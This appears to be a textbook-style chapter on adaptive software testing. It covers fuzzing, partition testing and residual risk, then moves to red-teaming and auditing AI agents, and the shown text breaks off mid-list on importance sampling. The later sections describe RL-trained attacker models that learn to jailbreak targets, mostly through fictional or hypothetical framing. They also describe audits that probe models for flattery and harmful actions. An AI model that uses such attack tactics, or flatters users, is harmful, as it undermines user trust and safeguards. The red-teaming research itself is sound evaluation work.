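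1. Start with a random list of ten payments.
2. Change one payment by up to $100 in either direction, without going above $1,000.
3. Run the program on the new list. If more money leaves the account than before, continue from the new list. Otherwise, return to the old one.
4. Stop when more than $10,000 leaves the account.

This typically takes a few hundred tests. PropEr's default search, simulated annealing, differs in that it sometimes accepts a worse input, which can help it escape a dead end (Löscher, 2017).

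The measure of closeness has to suit the fault. Suppose the program also pays twice whenever an amount is exactly $613, and the tester checks for double payments. Each random list has about a 1% chance of containing that amount, so random testing would find the fault after about 100 tests on average. A search that pushes every payment towards $1,000 would probably miss it.

Testers have used many other measures. *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (2026) gives examples including the number of instructions a program executes, used to find inputs that make it very slow, and the variety of ways a database carries out its queries. *PROGRESS* (2026) builds the measure from the property itself, rewarding tests for progress towards a violation. It works with JQWIK, a tool that also tries to simplify any failing input. For the payment program, the simplified input might be ten payments of exactly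 $1,000, which would make the missing fees easier to notice.

### Coverage-guided and directed fuzzing

A *fuzzer* runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and usually looks for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a *seed*, which is an input from a saved collection.
2. Decide how many new inputs to make from it. Fuzzing researchers call this number the seed's *energy*.
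3. Make those inputs by *mutation*, such as changing, deleting or copying a few bytes.
4. Run the program on each one.
5. Save any input that reaches new code as another seed.

Suppose a program accepts a file only if it begins with the letters PAID, and checks them one at a time. Four random bytes have about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. But each correct letter makes the program run more code, so the fuzzer saves that input and builds on it. If every mutation replaces one of the four bytes at random, and the fuzzer always uses its best seed, it needs about 1,024 tests per letter, or 4,100 in all. If the program compared all four letters at once, the fuzzer couldn't detect partial progress from coverage.

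A *directed* fuzzer tries to reach code that the tester has chosen, such as a function that someone has just changed. *BullsEye* (2026) describes AFLGo, a 2017 system by Böhme and colleagues, as the first practical one that uses this kind of feedback. Before testing, AFLGo calculates how far each block of code is from the target. A seed's distance is the average over the blocks it runs, and AFLGo multiplies the seed's usual energy by

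2^(10(p − ½))

where p is a score between 0 and 1 that favours closer seeds. A seed with p = 1 gets 32 times its usual energy, and one with p = 0 gets a thirty-second of it.

Averaging the distances can give less energy to a seed that gets closer to the target. Suppose one seed runs three blocks at distances 4, 3 and 2, for an average of 3. Another runs the same three blocks, plus one at distance 1 and two at distance 9. Its average is 4.7, so it receives less energy. Distance also does not account for how hard it is to satisfy the conditions along the way. A block may be one step from the target but behind a check that almost no input passes. *The Progress, Challenges, and Perspectives of Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2020) found that 13 of 42 directed fuzzers used AFLGo's approach, and warned that its focus on the shortest route can lead a fuzzer to neglect longer ones.

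Dividing effort among seeds is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. Each mutation is one play, and the payout is new code or a step towards the target. Suppose seed A has led to new code three times in 1,000 mutations, while seed B has produced nothing in 50. A has the higher observed rate, but B's true rate could be as high as 6% by the rule of three, while A's is unlikely to be above 0.8%. A bandit rule that picks the seed with the highest plausible rate would try B next, and return to A if B had still produced nothing after about 400 mutations.

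Fuzzing is harder than the textbook bandit problem because the reward from a seed falls as the fuzzer explores the code near it, and because new seeds keep appearing. *Multiple Targets Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2022) alternates between exploring new code and working on seeds that approach the targets, and adjusts the balance according to how many such seeds it finds. Testers can also use bandit methods to choose tests for AI agents.

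### Results from AI-guided fuzzing

Language models can write seeds that already have the structure a program expects. *SeedSmith* (2026) tested this on 23 known bugs from Magma, a benchmark of real programs. With AI-written seeds, four fuzzers triggered 22 of the bugs within 24 hours, compared with 20 using the default seeds. One of the two extra bugs took 23.25 hours, so a slightly smaller budget would have halved the gain. In five cases, the AI-written seed triggered the bug before the fuzzer made any mutations, so adaptive search did not contribute. The model may also have seen descriptions of some of Magma's bugs, which are public.

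*SDLLMFuzz* (2026) tested whether feedback adds anything to good seeds by comparing the standard fuzzer AFL++, AFL++ with AI-written seeds, and a system that keeps using test results to guide the AI model. The feedback system found the most bugs in both 24-hour and 48-hour runs on Magma.

*FunFuzz* (2026) used another AI-based fuzzer, Fuzz4All, as its baseline. Over three 24-hour runs on the C++ compiler G++, FunFuzz found 24 distinct failures and Fuzz4All found 12. These counts exclude duplicates, because many slightly different inputs can expose the same defect.

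*LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) compared its system, LISA, with two alternatives, running each for three hours. LISA covered 31% of the code in the SQLite database, more than the 14% covered by a language model without LISA's feedback and repair steps, but less than OSS-Fuzz, the conventional fuzzing baseline. OSS-Fuzz also covered more of the image library libpng, while LISA led on most of the other programs tested. SQLite and libpng both contain a lot of code for handling malformed inputs, and random mutations reach that code easily. The paper argues that covering it rarely exposes functional bugs, where a program runs normally but gives the wrong result.

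### Dividing inputs into groups

Fuzzers learn where to search as they go. In partition testing, the tester decides beforehand by dividing the inputs into groups. Researchers have compared this with random testing by calculating the chance that each finds at least one failure:

random testing: 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

partition testing: 1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × …

Here θ is the overall failure rate, n is the total number of tests, and θ₁ and n₁ are the failure rate and number of tests in group 1.

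Suppose eight of a program's 100 possible inputs cause failures. The tester puts 10 inputs in a small group and 90 in a large one, and can run ten tests. The table gives the chance of finding at least one failure.

| Tests | All 8 failures in the small group | All 8 failures in the large group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at random from all inputs | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| 5 from each group | 99.97% | 37.2% |
| 1 from the small group, 9 from the large | 80.0% | 56.7% |

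Splitting the tests evenly between the small group and the large group works very well if the tester has isolated the failures in the small group. It does worse than random testing if the failures are in the large group, because that group gets only half the tests.

The last row is proportional allocation, which is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. To see why, let w be a group's share of the inputs, so the group gets wn tests. The chance that all n tests pass, raised to the power 1/n, is then

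(1 − θ₁)^w₁ × (1 − θ₂)^w₂ × …

This is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' pass rates, so it can't exceed their ordinary weighted average, which is 1 − θ. The chance that every test passes is therefore at most (1 − θ)ⁿ, the same bound as under random testing.

Elaine Weyuker and Bingchiang Jeng proved in 1991 that dividing a program's inputs into groups of equal size, and running the same number of tests in each, is at least as good as random testing. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) covers groups of any size, with tests allocated in proportion to size, and includes a proof that no other allocation has this guarantee for every program. The proofs assume that groups don't overlap and that the tester draws inputs independently, with equal probability within each group. When the tests can't be divided in exact proportion, Chen and colleagues suggest starting with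 one test per group, then giving each further test to the group with the smallest fraction of its inputs tested.

The guarantee is useful to a tester who knows nothing about where failures are, but the gain may be small. One study divided the inputs into as many equal groups as there were tests, and took one test from each. On programs with deliberately inserted errors, this was on average 7.5% more effective than random testing, and at most 27%.

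A tester with good information can do much better, as the first column shows. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, simulated groups that were nearly uniform. About 2% of groups failed on almost every input, while the rest failed less than 5% of the time. The tester took one test from each group without knowing which kind it was. On average, it took 32 random tests to do as well as 25 partition tests. Dividing the inputs could easily take more work than running seven extra tests.

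Hamlet and Taylor varied these assumptions and still found random testing at least 80% as effective. They also noticed that the average failure rate in the simulation was about 4%, which is unrealistically high for released software. In their revised model, it mattered much more to test heavily where failures were likely than to make each group uniform.

They therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which gives extra tests to code written by the least experienced programmer, code that has failed before, and code changed late in the project. This risk-based allocation depends on those suspicions being right. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) later concluded that some earlier claims about the inefficiency of partition testing were wrong.

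### The dispute over adaptive random testing

*Adaptive random testing* spreads tests out because failures often occur in clusters of similar inputs. If an input passes, a nearby one will probably pass too, so the tester tries one farther away. A common version generates several random candidates for each test and runs the one farthest from all previous tests.

Studies had found that adaptive random testing needed fewer tests than random testing to reach the first failure. In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) argued that these studies had ignored the time needed to calculate distances between tests. With ten candidates per test, 10,000 tests require about 500 million comparisons. They ran almost ten trillion tests on 3,727 versions of programs with inserted faults. On a standard program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures in a few milliseconds, while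 adaptive random testing took too long to be practical. When both methods had the same small number of tests, the adaptive method was only slightly more likely to find a failure.

Arcuri and Briand's criticism included ARTOO, a version of adaptive random testing for object-oriented programs from Bertrand Meyer's group. Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, replied that the ARTOO paper had clearly reported that the method usually needed fewer tests but took 1.6 times as long on average. He agreed that total time was the better measure, but he rejected conclusions drawn from inserted faults, which he thought resembled typing mistakes more than errors in a programmer's reasoning. He also said his group had tested real software with real faults, contrary to Arcuri and Briand's description of the field. In *Code Coverage of Adaptive Random Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues, who support adaptive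 random testing, compared how much of the code it covered, which is another measure based on a fixed number of tests.

The time objection matters less when each test is slow. For the agent's log, choosing 500 spread-out actions would take about 1.25 million comparisons, which a computer can do far faster than a person can review one action. A bigger problem for an auditor is that spreading out the tests helps only slightly when the number of tests is the same. Spread-out reviews also aren't independent random draws, so 299 clean ones wouldn't automatically support a claim of "under 1%".

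### What a search that finds nothing shows

A fuzzer may run for a day without finding a bug. *Residual risk* is the chance that its next test will find one. The *discovery probability* is the chance that the next test will reach new code. If finding a new bug also counts as a discovery, residual risk can't be higher than the discovery probability.

Suppose a fuzzer runs 10,000 independent random tests, and 20 of them each reach some code that no other test reached. A test picked at random from the 10,000 has a 0.2% chance of being one of those 20, so the estimated chance that the next test will reach new code is also about 0.2%. If no test failed, the rule of three gives a tighter 95% limit on the failure rate, 0.03%. The 0.2% estimate is still useful for judging whether the fuzzer is still finding new behaviour.

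The usual *Good–Turing estimator* counts the pieces of code that have been reached exactly once. This exaggerates the chance that the next test will reach new code when a single test has reached many new pieces. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program where the 100th test raises the count from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 tests gives an estimated probability of 10.21, which is impossible. Counting the tests that reached those pieces, instead of the pieces themselves, gives an estimate of 3 in 100.

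Lee and Böhme compared both methods on eight real programs, with 20 runs of each. Counting tests reduced the typical error to about a fifth. For SQLite, the true discovery probability fell to 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The new estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes, while the usual one took almost six hours. However, on four programs with bugs, the new estimate was still about 40 to 350 times the chance of finding a bug, because most new code doesn't contain one.

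These estimates assume that the fuzzer keeps generating inputs in the same way. A coverage-guided fuzzer doesn't, because each new seed makes it more likely to reach code that earlier tests couldn't. Researchers call the resulting error *adaptive bias*. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that it makes ordinary estimators understate the risk. A tester who trusted one might stop even though reaching the permitted risk would take orders of magnitude more testing. According to *STADS* (2018), the bias is largest early on and shrinks as discoveries slow down.

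Böhme and colleagues proposed two corrections. One uses only results since a recent seed was added, and the other averages separate estimates for each seed, weighted by how often the fuzzer selects it. When Lee and Böhme tested both in 24-hour runs, the estimate from recent results was typically about 2,600 times too low. The average across seeds was about 70 times too high, or 33 times with their improved counting method. The overestimate may waste testing time, but the underestimate could lead someone to release unsafe software.

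*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests adapting the weighting that ecologists use for Thompson's adaptive cluster sampling. That would require calculating how likely the fuzzer was to generate each input, which is difficult after thousands of mutations and changes of seed.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the inputs this fuzzer generates. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) points out that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. If it looks only for crashes, it also can't detect the payment program's missing fees, however often it triggers that fault.

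### Finding faults and estimating reliability in use

Customers need to know how often software will fail in use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, distinguish *debug testing*, which searches for faults to fix, from *operational testing*, which draws inputs as they will occur in use. They compare the two by how often the program still fails after programmers have fixed the faults the tests found.

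The testing method that finds more faults can produce less reliable software. Suppose a program has one fault that affects 1 use in 1,000 and ten that each affect 1 use in 10 million, and debug testing finds the ten rare faults but misses the common one. Fixing those ten reduces the failure rate only from 0.1001% to 0.1%. Operational testing with 3,000 random uses has a 95% chance of finding the common fault, and fixing it reduces the rate to about 0.0001%, a thousand times lower.

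If a program's only fault causes one use in a million to fail, operational testing needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of finding it. A tester who suspects the right function might find it in an afternoon. Frankl and colleagues found cases where each method works better. Their comparison judged faults only by how often they cause failures, not by how much harm each failure does.

The value of operational testing depends on the tester's knowledge of how people will use the software. Chen and colleagues note that this information often doesn't exist for new products, and that usage can change or differ between customers. Even when testers have it, a strong claim requires very many tests. Hamlet and Taylor estimated that passing one test in each of 100 groups gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. Showing with 99% confidence that a program fails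 less than once in a million uses would take about 4.6 million operational tests without a failure.

After a programmer fixes a fault, passing the test that found it doesn't show that the program is reliable. Once the programmer adds the missing fees, the program will handle the list of ten $1,000 payments correctly, but it may still fail on other days. The tester would need a fresh random sample of realistic days to estimate how often the corrected program still fails.

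## Directing tests and red-teaming of AI models

An AI model can pass a test on one run and fail the same test on the next. A tester who pays for every run therefore has to decide which situations to try and how often to repeat each one.

In *red-teaming*, people or other AI models try to make a system fail. A tester using *active learning* chooses each test based on what they expect to learn from its result. A red team can use active learning to direct its attacks, and an auditor can use it to measure an error rate or a bias without attacking the system.

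### Choosing the next test

Suppose a tester can run the AI agent in a safe copy of its usual systems. The agent has failed 3 of 10 refund tasks, and nobody has tried a deletion task yet.

In *Thompson sampling*, the tester represents what they know about each failure rate as a probability distribution. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, f failures and s successes give a Beta(1 + f, 1 + s) distribution. This is Beta(4, 8) for refunds, with an average of 33%, and Beta(1, 1) for deletions, which is flat. The tester draws one random rate from each distribution and runs the task with the higher draw.

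This draw selects the deletion task 67% of the time, because its failure rate could still be anything. That chance falls to 46% after the agent passes the task once, 14% after five passes, and 5% after ten. The tester can also multiply each drawn failure rate by the seriousness of a failure. If a bad deletion is five times as serious as a bad refund, the deletion task is still selected 49% of the time after ten passes.

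*Upper-confidence-bound search* replaces the random draw with a bonus for tasks that the tester has rarely tried:

score = observed failure rate + β × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of tests so far, n is the number on the task being scored, and β sets how much to explore. Suppose the agent has failed 20 of 80 refund tests and 3 of 20 deletion tests. With β at 0.5, refunds score 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.37 and deletions score 0.15 + 0.24 = 0.39, so the next test is a deletion. Fuzzers can choose seeds in a similar way.

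As described so far, both methods learn about each task separately, which is impractical when there are a million possible prompts. *Bayesian optimisation* uses similarity between prompts to predict results for those the tester hasn't tried. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, applied it to chatbots and other generative models:

1. Test some random prompts from a large pool and score how offensive each reply is.
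2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score of every other prompt, and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Calculate each prompt's *expected improvement*, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero.
4. Test the prompts that look best on this measure, add the results to the data and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the best score so far is 0.3. A prompt with a predicted score of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.05 has an expected improvement of only 0.0004. A second prompt has a lower predicted score, 0.1, but its standard error of 0.4 raises its expected improvement to about 0.08, so the tester should try that one.

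A red team wants many different failures, but ordinary Bayesian optimisation looks for a single best result, so Lee and colleagues penalised wording that resembled earlier failures. In one experiment, they had 20,000 queries to find offensive replies from the chatbot BlenderBot-3B. A version of their method that also edited the prompts found more than three times as many failures as the baselines, and more varied ones.

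### Replaying 824 airline-service tests

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tested how much Thompson sampling could reduce the work of evaluating an AI agent. They used 70 airline customer-service scenarios from the benchmark τ-bench, such as booking a flight, changing a passenger's details or taking a payment. They first collected 824 trials, 6 to 17 per scenario, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o served a customer played by another copy of GPT-4o.

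They gave each scenario an impact weight before looking at any results:

- 5 if it called for an irreversible action
- 4 if it changed a record and involved a payment or a confirmation
- 3 if it changed a record without either
- 1 if it only looked up information

They then replayed the recorded trials under six allocation rules. Each time a rule selected a scenario, they revealed one more of that scenario's recorded results, in an order they had shuffled beforehand. They repeated this 30 times, using the same shuffled orders for every rule, and added up the impact weights of the failures found. For comparison, an "oracle" with access to every result in advance picked the most serious failures first. The table shows each rule's total as a percentage of the oracle's.

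| How the rule chooses a scenario | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: each scenario in turn | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| At random | 23.9% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 82.4% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling × impact | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
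| The same, with scenario features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

The last rule uses features of each scenario that the tester knows before running it, such as whether it involves a payment. A simple statistical model predicts the scenario's failure rate from these features, and the prediction carries as much weight as two trials.

With 50 trials, the adaptive rule found 3.5 times as much impact-weighted failure as uniform allocation. Much of this advantage came from avoiding the 24 scenarios that never failed in the recorded trials. Uniform allocation used 34% of its trials on them, compared with 2.8% for the adaptive rule. By 700 trials the gap had narrowed, with the adaptive rule finding 99.7% of the impact-weighted failure and uniform allocation 81%, since any rule that uses most of the recorded trials will find most of the failures.

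A simpler rule achieved most of the advantage without Thompson sampling. It scored scenarios by multiplying observed failure rate by impact, chose at random 10% of the time, and reached 82% with 50 trials. Adding scenario features improved Thompson sampling only at budgets of 50 and 100 trials. Thompson sampling clearly beat the simpler rule at 300 and 500 trials, which Maji and Ghose Chowdhury attribute to its exploring less as evidence accumulates.

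Failures were also common. The reported costs and failure counts imply that roughly 350 of the 824 trials failed, so even uniform allocation found about 21 failures in 50 trials. If an agent failed once in 300 runs, 50 trials would produce no failures about 85% of the time, and an adaptive rule would have almost nothing to learn from.

The total also counts repeats of the same problem, so a scenario that failed ten times in the same way would account for ten of the roughly 44 failures the adaptive rule found in its 50 trials. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

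The experiment covered one domain, and GPT-4o is now an old model whose failures may not resemble those of current agents. The impact weights were set by hand, and a mistake in them could steer tests away from serious problems. For example, a lookup gets a weight of 1 even if it might reveal another passenger's details. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn that a scenario with few trials should be treated as unexamined rather than safe.

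### Why a search can settle on one kind of failure

Many automated red teams train one AI model, the attacker, to write prompts that make another model misbehave. They often use *reinforcement learning*, in which the attacker tries many prompts and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains that this can lead the attacker to keep producing nearly identical successful attacks.

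Suppose the attacker writes 16 prompts for the same harmful request and four succeed. Group-relative policy optimisation, a common training method, scores each prompt as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The scores are the same whether the four successes use four strategies or one. If three of the four present the request as fiction, the update mostly reinforces fictional framing, and the next batch will probably contain more of it.

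Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the attacker's success and diversity together in three training runs. The attacker and the model it attacked took turns learning. At intervals, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava measured diversity as the average distance in meaning between prompts for the same request, and compared it with the distance before training.

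| Run | First prompt succeeds, before training | First prompt succeeds, after 12 rounds | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 85% | 63% |
| 2 | 0% | 58% | 61% |
| 3 | 0% | 77% | 63% |

The red team's success rate rose steadily, so tracking success alone would have missed the fall in the diversity of its attacks. Across the three runs, requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Part of the fall in measured diversity came from longer prompts, which tend to look more alike on this measure. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the attackers had kept 68–72% of their diversity. Tava decided to stop training after seeing some of the results, which can make the confidence intervals too optimistic.

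In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that an attacker's strategies narrowed even when it was trained against a defender that never changed, so the narrowing wasn't caused by the defender learning to block most of them. After 12 updates, that attacker had kept 50% of its diversity, compared with 89% for an attacker whose defender was also learning. After 24 updates, they had kept 52% and 55%, so the changing defender only delayed the narrowing. Each condition had only one run, and the exact figures could be quite different in another.

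An attacker may stop using strategies that still work. Late in training, 80–92% of the prompts written against the unchanging defender began with the same four words. In the last six updates, prompts with the most common opening succeeded 60% of the time, while those with other openings succeeded 47% of the time. The attacker had largely stopped writing prompts that would have exposed other failures.

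Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found that some human testers with strict time limits kept returning to one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. This could leave harder areas completely untested.

### Rewarding novelty and coverage

A simple remedy is to give the attacker extra reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tested such a reward, based on average similarity to a set of reference attacks. The reward slightly reduced the attacker's success on the kinds of goal used in training but increased it on new kinds. With some settings, however, it made training collapse, and the attacker almost never succeeded. *DiveR-CT* (2024) found that rewards for differing from past attempts encouraged diversity at first but became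 less effective as training continued.

An attacker can also earn such a reward by rewording the same strategy. Tava measured diversity in wording by the overlap of three-word phrases between prompts for the same request. This measure barely changed during training, even though the distance in meaning fell by about half against the unchanging defender, so a tester who measured only wording would have missed the narrowing in meaning.

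Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI separated the choice of goals from the search for attacks. An AI model first wrote a varied list of goals, each with its own test of success, and the attacker then learned to achieve them. The attacks became more diverse by standard measures, but the attacker still relied on a small set of tactics. They therefore had it make several attempts in a row, and rewarded each attempt for succeeding and for differing in style or tactics from earlier ones. The resulting attacks were considerably more diverse than those from earlier general methods and remained highly effective.

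*PIPETTE* (2026) rewards coverage more directly. During training, it keeps a dictionary of the attack strategies found so far and gives the attacker a higher reward for a strategy that the dictionary doesn't yet cover. It has to update the dictionary as the search proceeds, or the attacker could keep getting the higher reward for strategies it had already found.

A tester can also cap how much each kind of failure adds to a search's score. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a score that adds up min(nₖ, m) over all kinds of failure, where nₖ is the number of failures of kind k and m is the cap. With a cap of five, a search that finds 40 failures of one kind scores 5, while a search that finds eight failures of each of five kinds scores 25. Counting every failure, as in the airline experiment, would give both searches 40.

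### Grouping failures with ProbeLLM

Huang and colleagues used the capped score as a guide because optimising it directly is difficult. Their system, ProbeLLM, starts with questions from existing benchmarks and alternates between a broad search, which generates questions on topics it hasn't covered, and a local search, which makes small changes to a question it has already tried. It uses an upper-confidence-bound rule to choose which search to run and which earlier question to build on.

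The system then describes how each answer went wrong and groups similar errors into failure modes. To find where a failure mode ends, it compares failures at the edge of each group with the most similar questions that the model answered correctly. This can help a developer distinguish a general weakness in, say, unit conversion from trouble with a few unusual units.

The ProbeLLM team compared its method with two earlier automated methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, on the model Llama-3.1-8B. Across five sets of starting questions, the model got 71–90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, compared with 38–67% for AutoDetect and 35–46% for PAIR. The questions were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't show how often the model errs in ordinary use.

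ProbeLLM also found 19 groups of failures in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with four from the existing benchmarks. Both results came from about 240 grouped failures, so a larger sample doesn't explain the difference. But the local search creates similar questions, which could produce small, tight groups. A test that mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources before grouping them provides more convincing evidence. Few groups contained failures from both sources, and many contained only failures from ProbeLLM.

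The method needs questions with verifiable answers, so it would be harder to apply to an agent whose actions people judge differently. Human reviewers' assessments supported the quality of the questions and groups.

### Measuring bias with fewer queries

Active learning can also reduce the effort needed for measurement. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure whether a model ranks cases less accurately for one group of people than for another. For a system that detects toxic comments, ranking accuracy is the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one. If this chance is 90% for comments about one group and 76% for comments about another, the gap is 14 percentage points.

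The BAFA method trains two small models to imitate the audited system. Both must approximately match every score the auditor has seen so far, but one maximizes the gap between the groups and the other minimizes it. Together they give a range of plausible gaps. The auditor next queries the cases on which the two models disagree most, since those results should narrow the range fastest.

Hartmann and colleagues compared this with *stratified sampling* and with *power sampling*, which calculates the required sample size in advance. They counted how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below 0.02.

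| Audited system | BAFA | Imitation models with a stratified sample | Stratified sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-comment detector with an inserted bias | 144 | 457 | 5,956 | 8,436 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 340 | 512 | 1,748 | 5,396 |

The headline saving for the comment detector is 41-fold, but most of it came from using imitation models to estimate the gap. Choosing queries adaptively cut the number needed from 457 to 144, about a threefold saving. For GPT-4.1-mini, adaptive choice saved about a third. The comment detector's stratified figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 1,268 to 7,652.

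BAFA's advantage depends on the precision the auditor wants. With a permitted error of 0.05, BAFA needed 148 queries for GPT-4.1-mini and stratified sampling needed 212. In the first 100 to 120 queries on that model, BAFA was less accurate and more variable than the simpler methods, probably because the small imitation models were so unlike the system they imitated.

The same mismatch affects BAFA's reported range. The range contained the true gap in over 95% of checks on the comment detector, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise auditors not to treat the range as a guarantee when the imitation models differ greatly from the audited system. BAFA reduces the number of queries to the audited system, but it still requires considerable computing time, and people must label the cases in the pool with correct answers and groups.

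### Automated behavioural audits

Some failures appear only over a long conversation or while an agent is using tools. Anthropic's tool Petri tests for these using three AI models. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes how an auditor model invents a situation and simulates everything in it, including the user and any tool results. The target model responds, and a judge model scores how strongly the transcript shows the behaviour in question, such as flattering the user.

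Petri's auditor model adapts to the target's replies, so the share of conversations in which the target fails depends partly on how skilfully the auditor applies pressure. Developers first used Petri to explore possible failures, and later work extended it to help measure how often they occur. Estimating the failure rate in real use would require test situations that represent that use.

Petri can support a narrower comparison between models. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used it to test whether different training data had changed GPT-4.1's behaviour. GPT-5.5 acted as both auditor and judge, in conversations of up to 30 turns. Each retrained version went through 1,500 audits, one for each of 100 starting instructions in 15 failure modes. The original model was given the same instructions, so differences in difficulty between instructions largely cancelled out.

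These conversations and a set of multiple-choice questions led to different conclusions about how training had changed the model. The paper suggests that a short conversation may not apply enough sustained pressure to bring out a learned tendency, but it didn't test this explanation. An audit that finds no problems in 30 turns may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent will behave over hours of work.

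The choice of auditor can matter even more. In Petri, the auditor model simulates all tool results. *ANCHOR* (2026) instead connects an auditor to command-line agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, which take real actions in a live environment. Target models refused 20–79% of the time under Petri and never under ANCHOR. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 for harm and risk under Petri and 82.1 under ANCHOR.

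The ANCHOR team then gave Petri its own tasks, its role-play instructions and a stronger auditor model. Claude Haiku 4.5 still refused 82.6% of the time and scored 12.9. The team attributes the remaining gap to ANCHOR's specially trained auditor model and the software around it. The low score under Petri didn't show that the model would behave safely under a different audit. A safety claim based on a clean behavioural audit should name the auditor, the tools and the length of the conversations.

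### The "security theater" criticism

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI companies and policymakers verged on "security theater" by presenting red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern. They examined exercises on Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher and two versions of Claude, as well as a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference, and surveyed more than 100 research papers.

A review that covered six red-teaming exercises found no agreement on what red-teaming was, who should do it or what the red team should report. Only three of the exercises led to the publication of specific harmful outputs. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model, and it was often unclear whether the developer had fixed the problems. A company could therefore say it had red-teamed a model without disclosing how hard the testers had looked or what had changed as a result.

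Feffer and colleagues objected to treating red-teaming as sufficient evidence of safety, not to the practice itself. In every exercise, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They also warned that a company's own team may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, and that outsiders usually lack the power to block one.

Microsoft's red team responded to such doubts in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) with practical lessons and case studies. It argued for imitating realistic attacks on complete products, because tests of a model alone can miss weaknesses in the system around it. Feffer and colleagues had accepted that red-teaming finds real problems, and Microsoft's experience supports that view, but it doesn't settle whether the findings change decisions about release.

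*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) agrees that red-teaming is only a small part of the tools developers need, but attributes the problem partly to a narrow view of the practice. In military planning and cybersecurity, a red team questions whether a whole plan will work, whereas AI red teams have concentrated on technical flaws in models. On this view, a red team for the payment agent should also ask who receives the agent's alerts and whether anyone can stop a bad payment in time.

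Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for organisers of a red-teaming exercise to answer. Before testing, organisers should state which version of the system they are testing, what threat they have in mind and how much risk is acceptable. During the exercise, they should record the testers' expertise, time and access. Afterwards, they should report the resources used, the fixes proposed and who is responsible for making them. Feffer and colleagues also want reports to identify significant risks that the team knowingly left untested, which would help a later auditor decide where to look.

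## Estimating failures too rare to sample

A red team can show that a serious failure is possible. An operator deciding whether to release an agent also wants to know how often that failure will happen, but a random sample of ordinary size is too small to estimate the rate of very rare failures.

### Why direct sampling runs out

Supporting a claim of "under one in a million" at 95% confidence takes about three million trials without a failure, by the rule of three. Measuring such a rate takes many more, because the tester has to see the failure repeatedly. Yang, Mittal and colleagues calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that estimating a probability of one in a billion with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 billion runs.

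Rates this low can still matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that affected one message in a million would happen about 2,500 times a day.

The methods below make failures more common during the test, then correct the estimate for that increase. They still take hundreds or thousands of runs, so a program usually has to grade the results. The tester also needs to be able to rerun the system, for example by running the agent in a safe copy of its usual environment. The methods can't help an auditor who has only the finished log of 100,000 actions, because a one-in-a-million failure has about a 90% chance of not appearing in it.

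### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the tester draws cases from a distribution that produces more failures, then reweights the results:

1. Work out the probability p of each case in ordinary use.
2. Choose a second distribution, with probabilities q, that makes failures more common. It must be able to produce every failing case that could occur in ordinary use.
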